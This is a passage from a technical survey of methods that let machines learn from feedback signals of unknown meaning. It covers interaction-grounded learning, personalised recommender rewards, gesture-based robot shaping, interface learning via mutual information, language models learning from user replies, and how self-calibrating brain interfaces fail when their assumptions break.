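$$L(f,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[(f(x)-\psi(y))^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[(f(x)-\psi(y))^2\bigr]$$

Shuffling changes neither the average of $f(x)^2$ nor that of $\psi(y)^2$, so these terms cancel. What remains is $-2$ times the covariance of the two outputs, and under the weaker assumption this covariance is

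$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(x),\psi(y)\bigr) = \rho(1-\rho)\,(f_1-f_0)\,(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of these rounds that earned a reward. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark average outputs in rounds with and without a reward. If the machine guesses at random, "3" is right in 10% of cases, so a perfect predictor and decoder have a covariance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Two functions that always output 0 have a covariance of 0.

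Reversing both functions cancels the minus signs, so the covariance is 0.09 again. The machine can therefore sort the feedback into two groups but can't tell which group means "right". The formula also shows that the context must contain some clue to the reward. If the picture revealed nothing about whether "3" was right, $f_1 - f_0$ would be zero for every predictor, and all decoders would tie.

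### A separate sign for every action

With ten actions, the machine has ten decoders, and each could be reversed independently, giving $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. To choose between them, the designer needs, for each action, a baseline policy that takes that action reasonably often. The designer must also know whether the action is right clearly more or clearly less than half the time when the policy takes it.

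Random guessing works if every digit makes up well under half of the pictures, because each answer is then usually wrong. If a decoder outputs "right" for more than half of the random guesses, the machine swaps the decoder's "right" and "wrong" outputs.

This condition is stricter than the original one, which applied to all the actions together. Suppose 60% of the pictures show a 3. Random guesses are still right one time in ten overall, but the answer "3" is right 60% of the time. If the designer doesn't know this, the machine will reverse a correct decoder for "3" and learn to avoid that answer when it is right.

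Once the learner has determined the signs, it can learn the policy with a standard algorithm for observed rewards. Xie and colleagues prove that, with $K$ actions and enough rounds $N$ to get the signs right, the extra loss from decoding the feedback is at most proportional to $\sqrt{K^3/N}$. Keeping this bound the same with ten actions instead of three takes about 37 times as many rounds.

### Classification tasks and simulated brain scans

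Xie and colleagues first tested the method on 271 public classification data sets with at least three classes. The feedback consisted of two numbers, the action and the reward. Policies that observed the reward directly were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 36% for the new method and 16% for the original one. Always choosing the same action would have been right 25% of the time.

On 83 of the larger data sets, the new method reached 50%, again compared with 58% for observed rewards, so much of the earlier gap may come from a lack of data. The test was easy in one respect because the feedback contained the reward without noise, though the machine still had to discover which number to read and that 1 meant "right".

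In the second test, a simulated person in a scanner thinks of 7, 8 or 9. The machine receives the resulting brain activity as the context and shows a number. The feedback is a weighted average of the activity from seeing the number and the activity from judging whether it matches. A simulator based on real recordings of human brain activity produced the signals, each a list of 64 values from a small region of the parietal cortex.

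After 666 trials, the new method identified 89% of the numbers with 1% noise in the feedback, 77% with 5% noise and 64% with 10% noise. The original method stayed at about 33%, which is chance level.

This supports the claim that the method can separate a judgement from the sight of the digit, but no person took part and the test did not use EEG. The feedback also had to satisfy the weaker assumption, because the researchers mixed the two kinds of activity themselves. The simulated events lasted two seconds each, with seven seconds between them, so a real person would need about five hours in the scanner to produce as much data.

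### When independence holds only roughly

Hu and colleagues also tested their method on feedback that partly violates full independence. If a small part of the feedback depends on the action, no decoder can remove all the dependence between the feedback and the rest of the round, but the correct decoder may still leave the least dependence.

The noise with letters depends only on the reward. Other experiments replaced feedback pictures with a picture of a digit computed from the reward together with the action, the correct label, or both. With action-dependent noise, for example, answering "5" could produce a picture of a 2 if the answer was wrong and an 8 if it was right. The table gives the percentage of digits the learned policies named correctly.

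| What the replacement depends on | Hu and colleagues, 10% replaced | E2G, 10% replaced | Hu and colleagues, 30% replaced | E2G, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.0 | 25.0 | 57.8 | 16.8 |
| Reward and action | 73.6 | 21.6 | 42.8 | 16.4 |
| Reward and context | 72.1 | 15.4 | 51.4 | 24.6 |
| All three | 65.2 | 20.6 | 50.3 | 18.5 |

E2G's performance collapses more than we would expect from its objective. If 10% of the pictures are letters, a decoder that recognises only the digit 1 outputs 1 after 90% of right answers and never after wrong ones. With the perfect policy, it scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, far more than any reversed reading does. So the results are probably low because training failed to find the best solution, and better training might close part of the gap.

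Hu and colleagues prove that the best decoders for their objective satisfy independence exactly or nearly, but only if the feedback itself does. The only evidence that the method tolerates feedback that violates independence is therefore experimental.

The results also depend on $\beta$, the weight of the second term in the objective. Without noise, accuracy was 69.7% at $\beta = 5$, 81.6% at $\beta = 10$ and 72.7% at $\beta = 20$. In practice, a designer could not choose the best value by comparing accuracies, because measuring accuracy requires the true labels.

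### Users with their own signals

Maghakian and colleagues developed a version for recommender systems. The user is the context, the recommended item is the action, and the user's satisfaction is the latent reward. They assume $y \perp a \mid x, r$, so different users may express satisfaction differently, but each user must express it the same way for every item.

A click could mean opposite things for two users, so comparing feedback across users would not work here. Instead, the machine learns to guess which action it took from the user and the feedback. Maghakian and colleagues call this *inverse kinematics*, a term from robotics for working out a movement from its result. Under their assumption, the feedback can help with this guess only through what it reveals about the reward.

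Suppose the machine recommends one of ten films at random to a user who would enjoy only one of them. Before the feedback, each film has a probability of 10%. Feedback from a satisfied user raises the enjoyed film to 100%, while feedback from an unsatisfied user leaves the other nine at about 11% each. In general, if $f(x,a)$ is the probability that user $x$ enjoys item $a$, the probability of the action given the feedback is

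$$P(a \mid x,y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} f(x,a')} & \text{if the user was satisfied} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-f(x,a)}{K-\sum_{a'} f(x,a')} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

If the user would enjoy fewer than half of the $K$ items on average, the second expression is always below $2/K$, so the machine infers a reward whenever the feedback more than doubles the probability of the action it took.

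This breaks the symmetry for each user separately, so the condition must hold for every user. It fails again for the user who would enjoy six out of ten films. Feedback after an enjoyed film gives each of the six a probability of 17%, less than double the initial 10%, while feedback after a disliked film gives each of the other four 25%. The machine would therefore treat this user's dislikes as rewards, even if all the other users were hard to please.

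### Indifference and dislike

On data from a real recommender system, the machine sometimes learned to maximise obviously negative signals. Maghakian and colleagues attribute this to users ignoring most items. Strong dislike can then be as rare as enjoyment, and both depend on the item, so the doubling rule detects both.

The latent reward therefore has three values: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. To tell the two extremes apart, the machine needs a signal that satisfied users never give, such as pressing the dislike button, though dissatisfied users need not always give it. When the machine detects an extreme reaction, it records a reward of $-1/q$ if the user pressed the button and 1 if not, where $q$ is the designer's estimate of how often dissatisfied users press it.

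Suppose 20% of them do. With $q = 0.2$, a disliked item gets −5 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages −0.2. An ignored item gets 0, so the machine learns to avoid disliked items. But with $q = 0.5$, the penalty would be only −2 and the average would be $0.2 \times (-2) + 0.8 = 0.4$, so the machine would learn to seek them out. The method does not estimate $q$ from the data, so a designer who is unsure should choose a low value.

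### Recommending news and images

In their first simulation, Maghakian and colleagues gave 100 users a vocabulary of 100 words, half of them good and half bad. Half the users spoke normally, and the other half used good words for bad outcomes and bad words for good ones. The machine received each user's identity but not the meaning of any word, and its model sorted both the users and the words into the right groups.

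The second simulation used Facebook posts by five American news outlets. For readers of each outlet, the researchers estimated from real reaction counts whether each post was a good, neutral or bad experience, and used the "angry" reaction as the known negative signal. They compared the new method with two fixed rewards modelled on rewards Facebook had reportedly used. Rewarding emoji reactions led to posts that readers of CBS and CNN disliked, while rewarding comments did the same for readers of ABC, Fox News and The New York Times. The new method served all five groups about equally well.

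The researchers also used data on millions of interactions from an image recommendation service. The service's own algorithm optimized a reward that its engineers had built by hand. The new method did not receive this reward. The table shows the change relative to the service's algorithm, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reward values | +7% (0 to +15) | +3% (−2 to +5) | +7% (−25 to +27) |
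| Two reward values | +0.5% (−7 to +9) | −5% (−9 to −1) | +34% (+14 to +56) |

These intervals do not show that the method outperforms the hand-made reward, although Maghakian and colleagues write in their discussion that it does. The results do support using three values instead of two. In a second comparison, dislikes were 8% below the reference level with the three-value version and 31% above it with an algorithm that pursued only clicks. The reactions came from real users, but nobody asked them whether they were satisfied.

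### Guarantees for personalised feedback

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove that their method learns a good policy. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues changed how the machine infers the reward and proved that the modified method learns a good policy when the reward has only two possible values.

Suppose a user enjoys film A with probability 0.9, film B with probability 0.3 and none of the other eight. If the user enjoyed a film, the probability that it was A is 0.75 and that it was B is 0.25. The machine counts a reward only if this probability is at least 0.75 for the film it showed. It then values A correctly at 0.9 and B at 0 instead of 0.3, so A still ranks first. In general, this rule never overestimates an action's value and is exact for the best action.

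But the machine has to estimate these probabilities from limited data. If its estimate for A is 0.74, it misses every reward that A earns. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp threshold with a ramp, which in this example rises from 0 at a probability of 0.43 to 1 at 0.75. An estimate of 0.74 then counts as a reward of 0.97.

The proof has two main conditions:

- *Realisability*: the machine's class of functions contains the true average rewards and a decoder that recovers the reward from the user and the feedback without error. A single accidental click would violate this.
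- *Sparse rewards*: for every user, the average rewards of all the actions add up to at most some $M < K/2$, and the best action has an average reward of at least $\theta > M/(K-M)$. If a user would enjoy four out of ten films on average, there must be one that they would enjoy with a probability above two thirds.

Under these conditions, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as for the original algorithm. The loss is also larger when $\theta/M$ is closer to $1/(K-M)$, because feedback from satisfied and unsatisfied users is then harder to tell apart.

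Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a version of the digit task in which a right answer produces the next digit and a wrong one produces the previous digit. A 6 means "right" if the picture shows a 5 and "wrong" if it shows a 7. Their better algorithm, which explores less as it learns, identified 90.3% of the digits correctly with the ramp and 89.4% with the sharp threshold. Four runs with a spread of about 4 points are too few to show that the ramp helps in this task, although they conclude that it clearly does.

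They also tried feedback in words. For each of 20,000 questions, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller model wrote four bad ones. The large model then simulated a user's reaction to each answer, following an instruction about whether the user was satisfied. A third language model learned from these reactions to choose better answers. This is weak evidence about signals of unknown meaning, since a pretrained language model has already learned what "thanks, that helps" means.

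Real comments could also violate the independence assumption. If a user writes "no, Lyon is not the capital of France", the comment reveals which answer the machine gave. The machine could then infer its action from the comment with near certainty and count the mistake as a reward.

### Tasks with several steps

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the personalised version to tasks in which the machine takes several steps and receives feedback only at the end. The feedback may depend on the user and the final state, but the path to that state and the last action can affect it only through the reward.

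The machine first learns how to reach each possible final state and ignores those it can rarely reach. It then takes random actions in the remaining states to learn how to interpret the feedback there. Finally, it learns a policy for the whole task.

In some final states, all actions are equally good or bad, for example when a conversation is stuck and every reply is useless. The feedback then contains no information about the action, so the machine can't tell whether the state is good or bad, and the designer has to supply the state's value.

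The total loss grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. Over a million attempts, ignoring the other factors, this is about 32,000 lost rewards instead of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues leave the best possible rate as an open question.

In a simulated three-step task, the average reward approached 0.7 after 40,000 attempts, compared with 0.729 for the best policy. A second test used about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, in which the machine had to ask a clarifying question and then make the booking. It reached 0.95 out of 1. The theory assumes that how an action affects the next state doesn't depend on the context. This seems doubtful for dialogue, because the answer to a clarifying question depends on what the user wants.

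Zhang and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Xu and co-workers on feedback in natural language. Its guarantees depend on the machine being able to verify the signals reliably.

### Choosing a version

| Version | Besides the reward, feedback may depend on | What breaks the symmetry | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | Nothing | A policy known to be bad | Loss grows as $T^{2/3}$ | Digits |
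| Action-inclusive (2022) | Action | For each action, a policy known to be good or bad | Extra loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Classification data, simulated brain scans |
| Information-theoretic (2024) | Nothing in theory, a little of anything in tests | A policy known to be bad | Covers the objective, not the policy | Digits with noise |
| Personalised (2022) | User or other context | Rare rewards, plus a known negative signal for three values | None | Simulated users, data from a real service |
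| Personalised, with proof (2024) | User or other context | Rare rewards for every user | Loss grows as $T^{2/3}$ | Digits, simulated comments |
| Several steps (2026) | User and final state | Rare rewards, or a value set by the designer | Loss grows as $T^{3/4}$ | Simulated task, booking dialogues |

For a brain interface with a single user, the action-inclusive version seems the best fit, because differences between people don't matter and the response may depend on what the machine shows. But the response to a mistake may also depend on how large the mistake is. In the experiments with remembered faces, the P300 varied with the distance between the picture and the target. If a person thinking of 8 reacts less strongly to a 7 than to a 1, someone thinking of 2 may react more strongly to the 7, in which case the feedback also depends on the context.

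Only the image service data contain real users' reactions to real recommendations. Volunteers in the EEG grid experiments taught a machine live with signals that had no agreed meaning, but nobody did so in any of the tests in the table.

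## Learning the meaning of commands from other evidence

So far, the machine has relied on a list of tasks, known facts about the stimuli or a policy known to be bad. It doesn't need any of these if it has another way to tell whether it is doing well, such as a reward it can measure itself. It could then learn the task by trial and error even without a teacher, but the teacher's commands speed up learning once the machine has worked out what they mean.

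### Gestures that speed up trial and error

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes a robot controller of this kind called TICS, after its four parts (task, instruction, contingency and shaping). The teacher guides the robot with gestures. The robot can recognise each gesture and treats it as standing for an action, but has to learn which one. It also receives evaluations whose meaning is already known, which can be a programmed reward, the teacher's nods and head shakes, or both. TICS uses these evaluations to interpret the gestures, whereas the robot in the 2013 experiment checked guidance words against a list of tasks.

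The robot stores a preference $p(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$ and turns these preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{p(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{p(s,b)}}$$

It stores preferences for each gesture in the same way. Learning then takes four steps:

1. The robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives a verdict $f$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. It updates $p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \beta f$, where $\beta$ sets the speed of learning. If it learns from a reward $r$, it replaces $f$ with $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which measures how much better the step turned out than expected. Here $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is the robot's estimate of future reward and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards.
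2. It looks up the gesture $i$ that it has seen most often in state $s$. Because of this record, the teacher doesn't have to repeat gestures, and an occasional misread gesture does little harm.
3. It changes the gesture's preference $p(i,a)$ by the same amount as $p(s,a)$.
4. To choose its next action, it compares the probabilities for the state with those for the gesture. It follows the set with the larger gap between the best and second-best action.

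Suppose the teacher has pointed up in 20 cells of a maze, and in each of them the robot has gone north once and received a nod. With $\beta = 0.1$ and four possible actions, the preference for north learned for each cell is 0.1, which gives north a probability of only 27%. The preference for north learned for the gesture has been updated 20 times, so it is 2, which gives north a probability of 71%. If the teacher points up in a cell the robot has never visited, the robot will probably go north.

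Gestures reduce how much the robot has to learn because there are far fewer gestures than states. With 864 states and nine actions, the robot would have to learn 7,776 preferences without gestures. With nine gestures, it needs only 81 preferences and a record of which gesture belongs to each of the 864 states.

### How many signals the gestures save

Najar and colleagues simulated two tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. The table shows how many steps slow sessions took (the 99th percentile of 1,000 sessions).

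| Evaluation | Sorting, no gestures | Sorting, gestures | Maze, no gestures | Maze, gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 503 | 103 | 393 | 39 |
| Reward | 2,476 | 1,298 | about 25,000 | 3,011 |

In 716 of the 1,000 sorting sessions with only the reward, the learner never found the shortest solution, so the figure of 2,476 can only apply to the other 284. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that the maze figures are rough. They counted the maze as learned once the robot reached the goal in fewer than 24 steps, which is easier from a starting cell near the goal.

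The gestures also saved the teacher work. In the most demanding sorting session, the teacher had to give 563 verdicts without gestures, but only 106 verdicts and 53 gestures with them. In the maze, the teacher had to give 568 verdicts without gestures, compared with 46 verdicts and 181 gestures with them.

A known reward can leave a gesture's meaning ambiguous. In some maze cells, going north and going east are equally good. If the teacher points up to mean north but the robot has already learned to go east, the robot will start to associate the gesture with east. When the robot learned only from the reward and the teacher gave gestures in half the cells, slow sessions took about 67,000 steps, far more than without gestures. The slowdown disappeared in a maze with only one best move per cell, and also when the teacher gave verdicts, since a head shake after a move east corrects the mistake.

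The researchers then tested the method on a real robot, which sorted plain and patterned objects. With 72 possible states, the gestures reduced the average number of signals from 235 to 164 and the training time from 33 minutes to 25. With 864 states, the number of signals fell from 466 to 215 and the time from 67 minutes to 31. The saving with 864 states is probably greater than these figures show, because the robot still had not fully learned the task after an hour of verdicts alone.

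However, the only teacher was Najar, who knew how the algorithm worked. A screen on the robot's head also showed which gesture the robot had recorded for the current state, so he could repeat a gesture only when necessary. Other teachers might need more signals, especially without the screen.

### A language invented during a game

TICS requires a fixed set of gestures that the robot can already tell apart. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) instead lets the user invent a language. The user and a computer play a game with stacks of coloured blocks, starting with no shared language. The user tells the computer how to rearrange the blocks, and teaches it the language by pointing out the correct arrangement. The computer then knows the intended outcome, and only the meaning of the words remains unknown.

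One outcome can still fit several meanings. Suppose the user types "zop ti" and points to an arrangement in which the leftmost stack has lost a block. If that stack was also the only red one, the command could refer to its position or its colour. The computer can find out which when the user gives the same command in a situation where the two meanings lead to different outcomes, such as one with the red stack on the right.

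### A theory of communication without a shared language

In TICS and the block game, the machine finds out whether it has succeeded. Juba and Sudan studied more generally what two parties who do not share a language can achieve with this kind of feedback. *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008) covers a single goal, in which one player wants to solve a hard computational problem and the other is powerful enough to help. If the second player is sufficiently helpful, the first can succeed without a common language, even on some problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps only in an impractical amount of time.

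Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, extended the idea to other goals. They argue that communication without a common language is possible if the two parties' goals are compatible and verifiable. In the theory they later developed with Goldreich, an imaginary referee judges whether the user has reached the goal. *Sensing* is the user's ability to estimate the referee's judgement. A partner counts as helpful if at least one strategy would let the user reach the goal with that partner, whatever has happened before.

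With sensing, the user can work through a list of possible strategies, keeping the current one as long as sensing indicates progress and otherwise moving on to the next. This succeeds if sensing never indicates progress by mistake and does indicate it for at least one strategy on the list. The user then fails only a limited number of times before finding a strategy that works. It must be able to recover from these failures, so the argument doesn't cover tasks in which one wrong move makes success impossible.

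The method can be slow because nine gestures can stand for nine actions in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways, and the user might try all the wrong ones first. But if the user learns after every gesture whether its guess was right, it can test the gestures separately. It then makes at most eight wrong guesses for the first gesture, seven for the second and so on, or 36 in total. Designing an efficient user is therefore a learning problem. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) reports that later work in this theory claims it is equivalent to designing an online learning algorithm, which learns from examples as they arrive.

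Juba also concludes in *Compatibility among Diversity* that a device needs sensing to work with a diverse population of partners. For example, if two teachers give identical signals for mirror-image tasks, a machine that can't sense success has to treat them the same way, and it will fail at least one of them. The EEG grid cursor worked without sensing success because its designers allowed only a limited range of teachers.

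### Looking for an interface that users find intuitive

Sometimes the machine has no reward, verdicts, known outcomes or list of tasks. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) tried to learn an interface in this situation. The interface turns a user's commands into actions, for example muscle signals into movements of an artificial limb. It can observe the command $x$, the current state $s$ and the next state $s'$, but not what the user is trying to do.

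In place of sensing, Reddy and colleagues make an assumption about people: the more intuitive an interface is, the less noisy their commands will be. Someone using a keyboard with scrambled letters will often press the wrong key. The method therefore looks for the interface with the highest mutual information between the commands and the changes they cause:

$$I(x;\,(s,s')) = I(s;\,x) + I(x;\,s' \mid s) = H(x) - H(x \mid s,s')$$

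$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term in the middle is high if the user gives predictable commands in each state. The second term is high if the commands affect what happens next. The total score is high if the user gives many different commands and an observer could infer each one from the change it caused.

The formula does not fully express the assumption, though. The two terms in the middle are $H(x) - H(x \mid s)$ and $H(x \mid s) - H(x \mid s,s')$. Adding them cancels out $H(x \mid s)$, which measures how noisy the commands are in a given state.

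For example, suppose each of four keys moves a cursor in a different direction. An observer can always tell from the move which key the user pressed, so $H(x \mid s,s')$ is zero. If the user presses all four keys equally often, the score is 2 bits. A sensible layout and a scrambled one on which the user presses keys at random both get this score. If two keys cause one move and the other two cause another, the score falls to 1 bit.

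In theory, the score can detect an interface that ignores commands or confuses them with one another, but not always one that is hard to use. In practice, the machine estimates the score from limited data by training a neural network to distinguish real combinations of commands and changes from combinations with a command taken from another moment. This estimate might still be higher when the user's commands are more orderly, so the method has to be tested in experiments.

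Reddy and colleagues first calculated the score for recordings from earlier studies of five tasks. People did better with interfaces that had higher scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. One set of recordings, from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags, at first gave a strong negative correlation. To prevent crashes, a helpful assistant often ignored the player's commands, which lowered the score. The correlation became positive when the researchers measured the effect of commands on the end of the game instead of the next moment. But they found this by looking at how well people had played, and the method is supposed to work without that information. They name the choice of time span as the method's main limitation.

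### A rotated mouse and hand gestures

Twelve people then used a mouse to move a cursor to a target while the interface rotated their movements by an unknown angle. Each person tried five random angles and, in a separate phase, up to 30 angles proposed by the method, with ten attempts at each. People reached the target much faster with the angles the method learned to choose than with random ones, and their performance approached that of a program that always moved straight to the target.

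For most participants, the final angle was close to 0° or 180°. At 180°, the cursor moves in the opposite direction to the mouse. People can get used to this fairly easily, and one participant reported imagining the opposite of the normal movement. The same participant found 90° the hardest.

The two results are mirror images of each other. Mutual information stays the same if we swap commands or effects one for one, so only people's habits can favour an interface over its reverse. If people learn to use both with equal consistency, the method cannot distinguish them. The same could happen if an interface swapped a spacecraft's left and right thrusters.

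A reversed interface does less harm here than on the EEG grid, because users can compensate by moving the mouse in the opposite direction, which they can't do with brain responses. They would still have to get used to the reversal. A designer who knows which direction is natural could start with that one.

When the method chose the angles, participants agreed more strongly that the system improved over time, with an average rating of 5.83 out of 7 compared with 3.33 for random angles. But they did not feel significantly more in control.

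In a second test, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to turn the distances from the thumb to the other four fingertips into thrust. After 200 games, Reddy usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed successfully. The final interface could not fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine, but Reddy could still control the descent by alternating this combination with the right thruster. Part of the improvement may have come from Reddy's practice during these games. The study doesn't show whether the method would work for an inexperienced user or an interface with many more adjustable numbers.

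### Language models that read users' replies

Pretrained language models start with far more information about people, including what "great" and "not that one" usually mean, so the main unknown is the task. This resembles starting a speller with other people's EEG data, except that many users share the same words.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game. A person and a model saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the person described three to five of them for the model to select. People often reacted to the model's choices in their next message, for example with "good" or "try again". After each round of games, the original pretrained model used these messages to classify each earlier choice as good or bad. The researchers then trained the playing model on the choices classified as good.

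Over six rounds, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers retested the first version of the model at the end, it succeeded in 33% of games, so little of the improvement came from the players' own learning. Human pairs succeeded in every game.

The model classified more than 60% of the feedback correctly in each round. But when it classified a reply as positive, people judging the same exchange considered the reply positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that training on positive feedback alone worked better than using negative feedback as well. When there are many possible selections, knowing that one was wrong does little to identify the right one.

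Learning from ordinary chats is harder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback in two large collections of real conversations. Using the content of a user's feedback as well as its tone improved a model's answers to short test questions, but not to longer, more complex ones.

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does not classify replies at all. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a long answer and complains. The model computes the probability of each word of its answer twice, once with the complaint in view and once without it:

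$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation before the answer, $o$ is the user's reply and $y_i$ is a word of the answer. If the reply is a complaint that reduces a word's probability from 0.4 to 0.01, the difference in log probability is about −3.7, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the probability doesn't change, the model learns nothing from that word.

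Such a method could therefore fail if the user has a private vocabulary. If a user says "banana" to express disapproval, the word may barely change the probabilities or change them in irrelevant ways. A language model might still learn the private words if the user mixed them with ordinary ones, as the simulated teacher did in the 2011 robot study.

### Polite users and failures they can't see

Replies can be misleading even when users choose ordinary words. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that shopped for simulated users. A second model read the users' reactions, and every night the shopping model was trained on the attempts that the second model judged successful. In the first test with realistic users, the model reading the reactions mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success. After one night of training on such mistakes,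 three of five shopping models almost completely stopped buying.

A later reader first decided whether a reaction was a clear verdict. This reduced the error from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the reader recognised only 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. Four of five models then did well for two weeks before gradually getting worse, for reasons Kongsilp leaves open. The test somewhat favoured this reader, because its instructions included an example almost identical to one of the earlier failures. A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. The one that labelled the training data mistook half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions for approval, although it had written them itself.

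In another test, simulated customers asked for help with flights and shop orders but could not see the database that the model was supposed to change. They often thanked the model after it had failed. The reader correctly judged that they were satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as successful were failures. In Juba and Sudan's terms, the model lacked reliable sensing. Reading the replies more accurately would not have helped, because the customers did not know whether the model had succeeded.

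## What happens when the teacher breaks the assumptions

A self-calibrating interface assumes that the task the teacher wants is on its list of possible tasks, that the teacher seldom makes mistakes, and that the goal and the meaning of the signals stay the same. When one of these assumptions fails, the machine may never reach a decision, or it may confidently choose the wrong task.

### A task that is not on the list

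Grizou and colleagues assume that the list of possible tasks includes the one the user wants. Their stopping rule compares the listed tasks only with one another, so it can accept a task that fits poorly if the others fit worse.

Suppose a cursor moves along a row of 11 cells. The user wants it to reach cell 6, but the designer has listed only cells 4 and 9 as possible targets. The user presses one unmarked button after every step towards cell 6 and another after every step away from it, without mistakes. The cursor makes 40 moves and crosses each of the ten boundaries between cells twice in each direction. If the system assumes the target is cell 4 and labels each move "towards" or "away" accordingly, it mislabels only the moves across the two boundaries between cells 4 and 6, so 32 of the 40 labels are right. If it assumes cell 9, it mislabels the moves across three boundaries, so 28 are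 right.

We can score both cells with the pseudo-likelihood, ignoring the allowance for teacher mistakes and the small effect of leaving out one signal at a time. The decoder for cell 4 is right 80% of the time, so each signal that fits scores 0.68 and each signal that does not scores 0.32, as in the earlier example. For cell 9, the scores are 0.58 and 0.42. The odds in favour of cell 4 are then

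$$\frac{0.68^{32}\times 0.32^{8}}{0.58^{28}\times 0.42^{12}} \approx 67$$

to 1. This gives a confidence of 0.985, well above the threshold of 0.9, and the machine heads for cell 4. If the designer had listed cell 6, it would have beaten cell 4 by about two billion to one.

An absolute test would check whether the winning task fits the signals well, not just better than the other tasks. CURSOR's score is a step towards such a test, since Grizou and colleagues compare each face's prediction error with the error after shuffling the EEG responses. In the row of cells, a similar test would add a "none of these" option that gives every signal a score of 0.5. Cell 4 would still beat this option by about 500 to 1, because most of its labels are right. The test would therefore detect when nothing on the list resembles the wanted task, but it would miss cases where the wanted task is absent and close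 neighbours are listed.

Requiring a minimum accuracy does not help much either. A good ErrP decoder also achieves 80% accuracy when the target is on the list, so the machine can't distinguish clear signals about a missing target from noisy signals about a listed one.

The machine could learn more from where the misfits occur. In the example, all eight occur at the two boundaries between cells 4 and 6, where every signal contradicts cell 4. If random noise caused them, the chance of all eight falling on those eight moves would be about one in 77 million. With EEG, the machine would need many more moves in each place to detect such a pattern.

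The PIN interface can detect when no digit fits the user's presses, which will eventually happen if the user wants something other than a digit. But a mistaken press can also eliminate every digit, so an empty list doesn't show which assumption failed.

Another remedy is to do without a fixed list, as CURSOR does when it searches a space of faces. Grizou and colleagues also suggested a particle filter for the grid method, which keeps a sample of possible tasks and replaces the poor ones with variations on the good ones. In the example, variations on cell 4 would soon include cell 6. Iturrate and colleagues describe experiments by Orsborn and co-workers with implanted electrodes. The decoder started out random and learned on the assumption that the path to a target should be straight. Iturrate and colleagues think their own method could be extended to unknown targets in such settings.

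### Mistaken verdicts

One wrong press in the PIN interface can permanently eliminate the right digit, because that digit would then require the same button to mean both colours. The grid method tolerates mistakes better because it assumes that the teacher gives the wrong verdict with probability $\alpha$, which Grizou and colleagues set to 0.1.

To see what happens if $\alpha$ is wrong, suppose there are two possible tasks, the decoder reads every verdict perfectly, and the teacher makes a mistake on 10% of moves. Only moves on which the tasks disagree matter. Each verdict on such a move multiplies the odds of the task it supports by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, and the machine stops once the odds of either task exceed 9 to 1.

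| Assumed error rate | Factor per verdict | Lead needed to stop | Chance of choosing the wrong task | Average number of informative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 verdict | 10% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 2 verdicts | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3 verdicts | 0.1% | 3.7 |

If the assumed mistake rate $\alpha$ is too low, the machine stops after a single verdict and is wrong whenever that verdict is wrong. If $\alpha$ were zero, one mistake would permanently rule out the right task. Setting $\alpha$ too high adds only a few moves here, so a designer who is unsure should choose a higher value, though at 50% the machine would learn nothing.

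Self-calibration makes a low $\alpha$ less harmful, because the decoder learns from the same flawed verdicts. If a decoder reads 80% of brain responses correctly and the teacher errs 10% of the time, its readings match the labels of the right task only 74% of the time. The confusion matrix reflects this lower accuracy, so each signal carries less weight. But measuring that accuracy takes many signals, so the danger is greatest at the start. Iturrate and colleagues used a distribution with heavier tails partly to make the machine less sensitive to incorrect verdicts.

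### Changing the goal midway

The grid method combines all the evidence as if it concerned a single target, so Iturrate and colleagues say that users should not change their target while the machine is still identifying it. They expect a change to delay the decision, perhaps exponentially, and to introduce errors into the labels once the machine settles on a target.

In the same row of 11 cells, now with every cell on the list, suppose the user wants cell 3 for 40 moves and then cell 9 for 40 moves. If the cursor again crosses all the boundaries equally often, the labels implied by cell 3 are now right 70% of the time. The same is true of cell 9 and the cells between them, because any boundary that counts against one of these cells in one half of the session counts in its favour in the other. These seven cells are therefore tied, and the machine's data resemble those from an ordinary session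 with noisy signals.

From then on, each new move favours cell 9, so the delay is about as long as the time the user spent on the old goal. It does not grow exponentially with that time, although the delays from several changes would add up. The change does more damage to the labels. When the machine accepts cell 9, it relabels the first 40 signals to fit that goal and gets 24 wrong. It then uses these labels for every later task.

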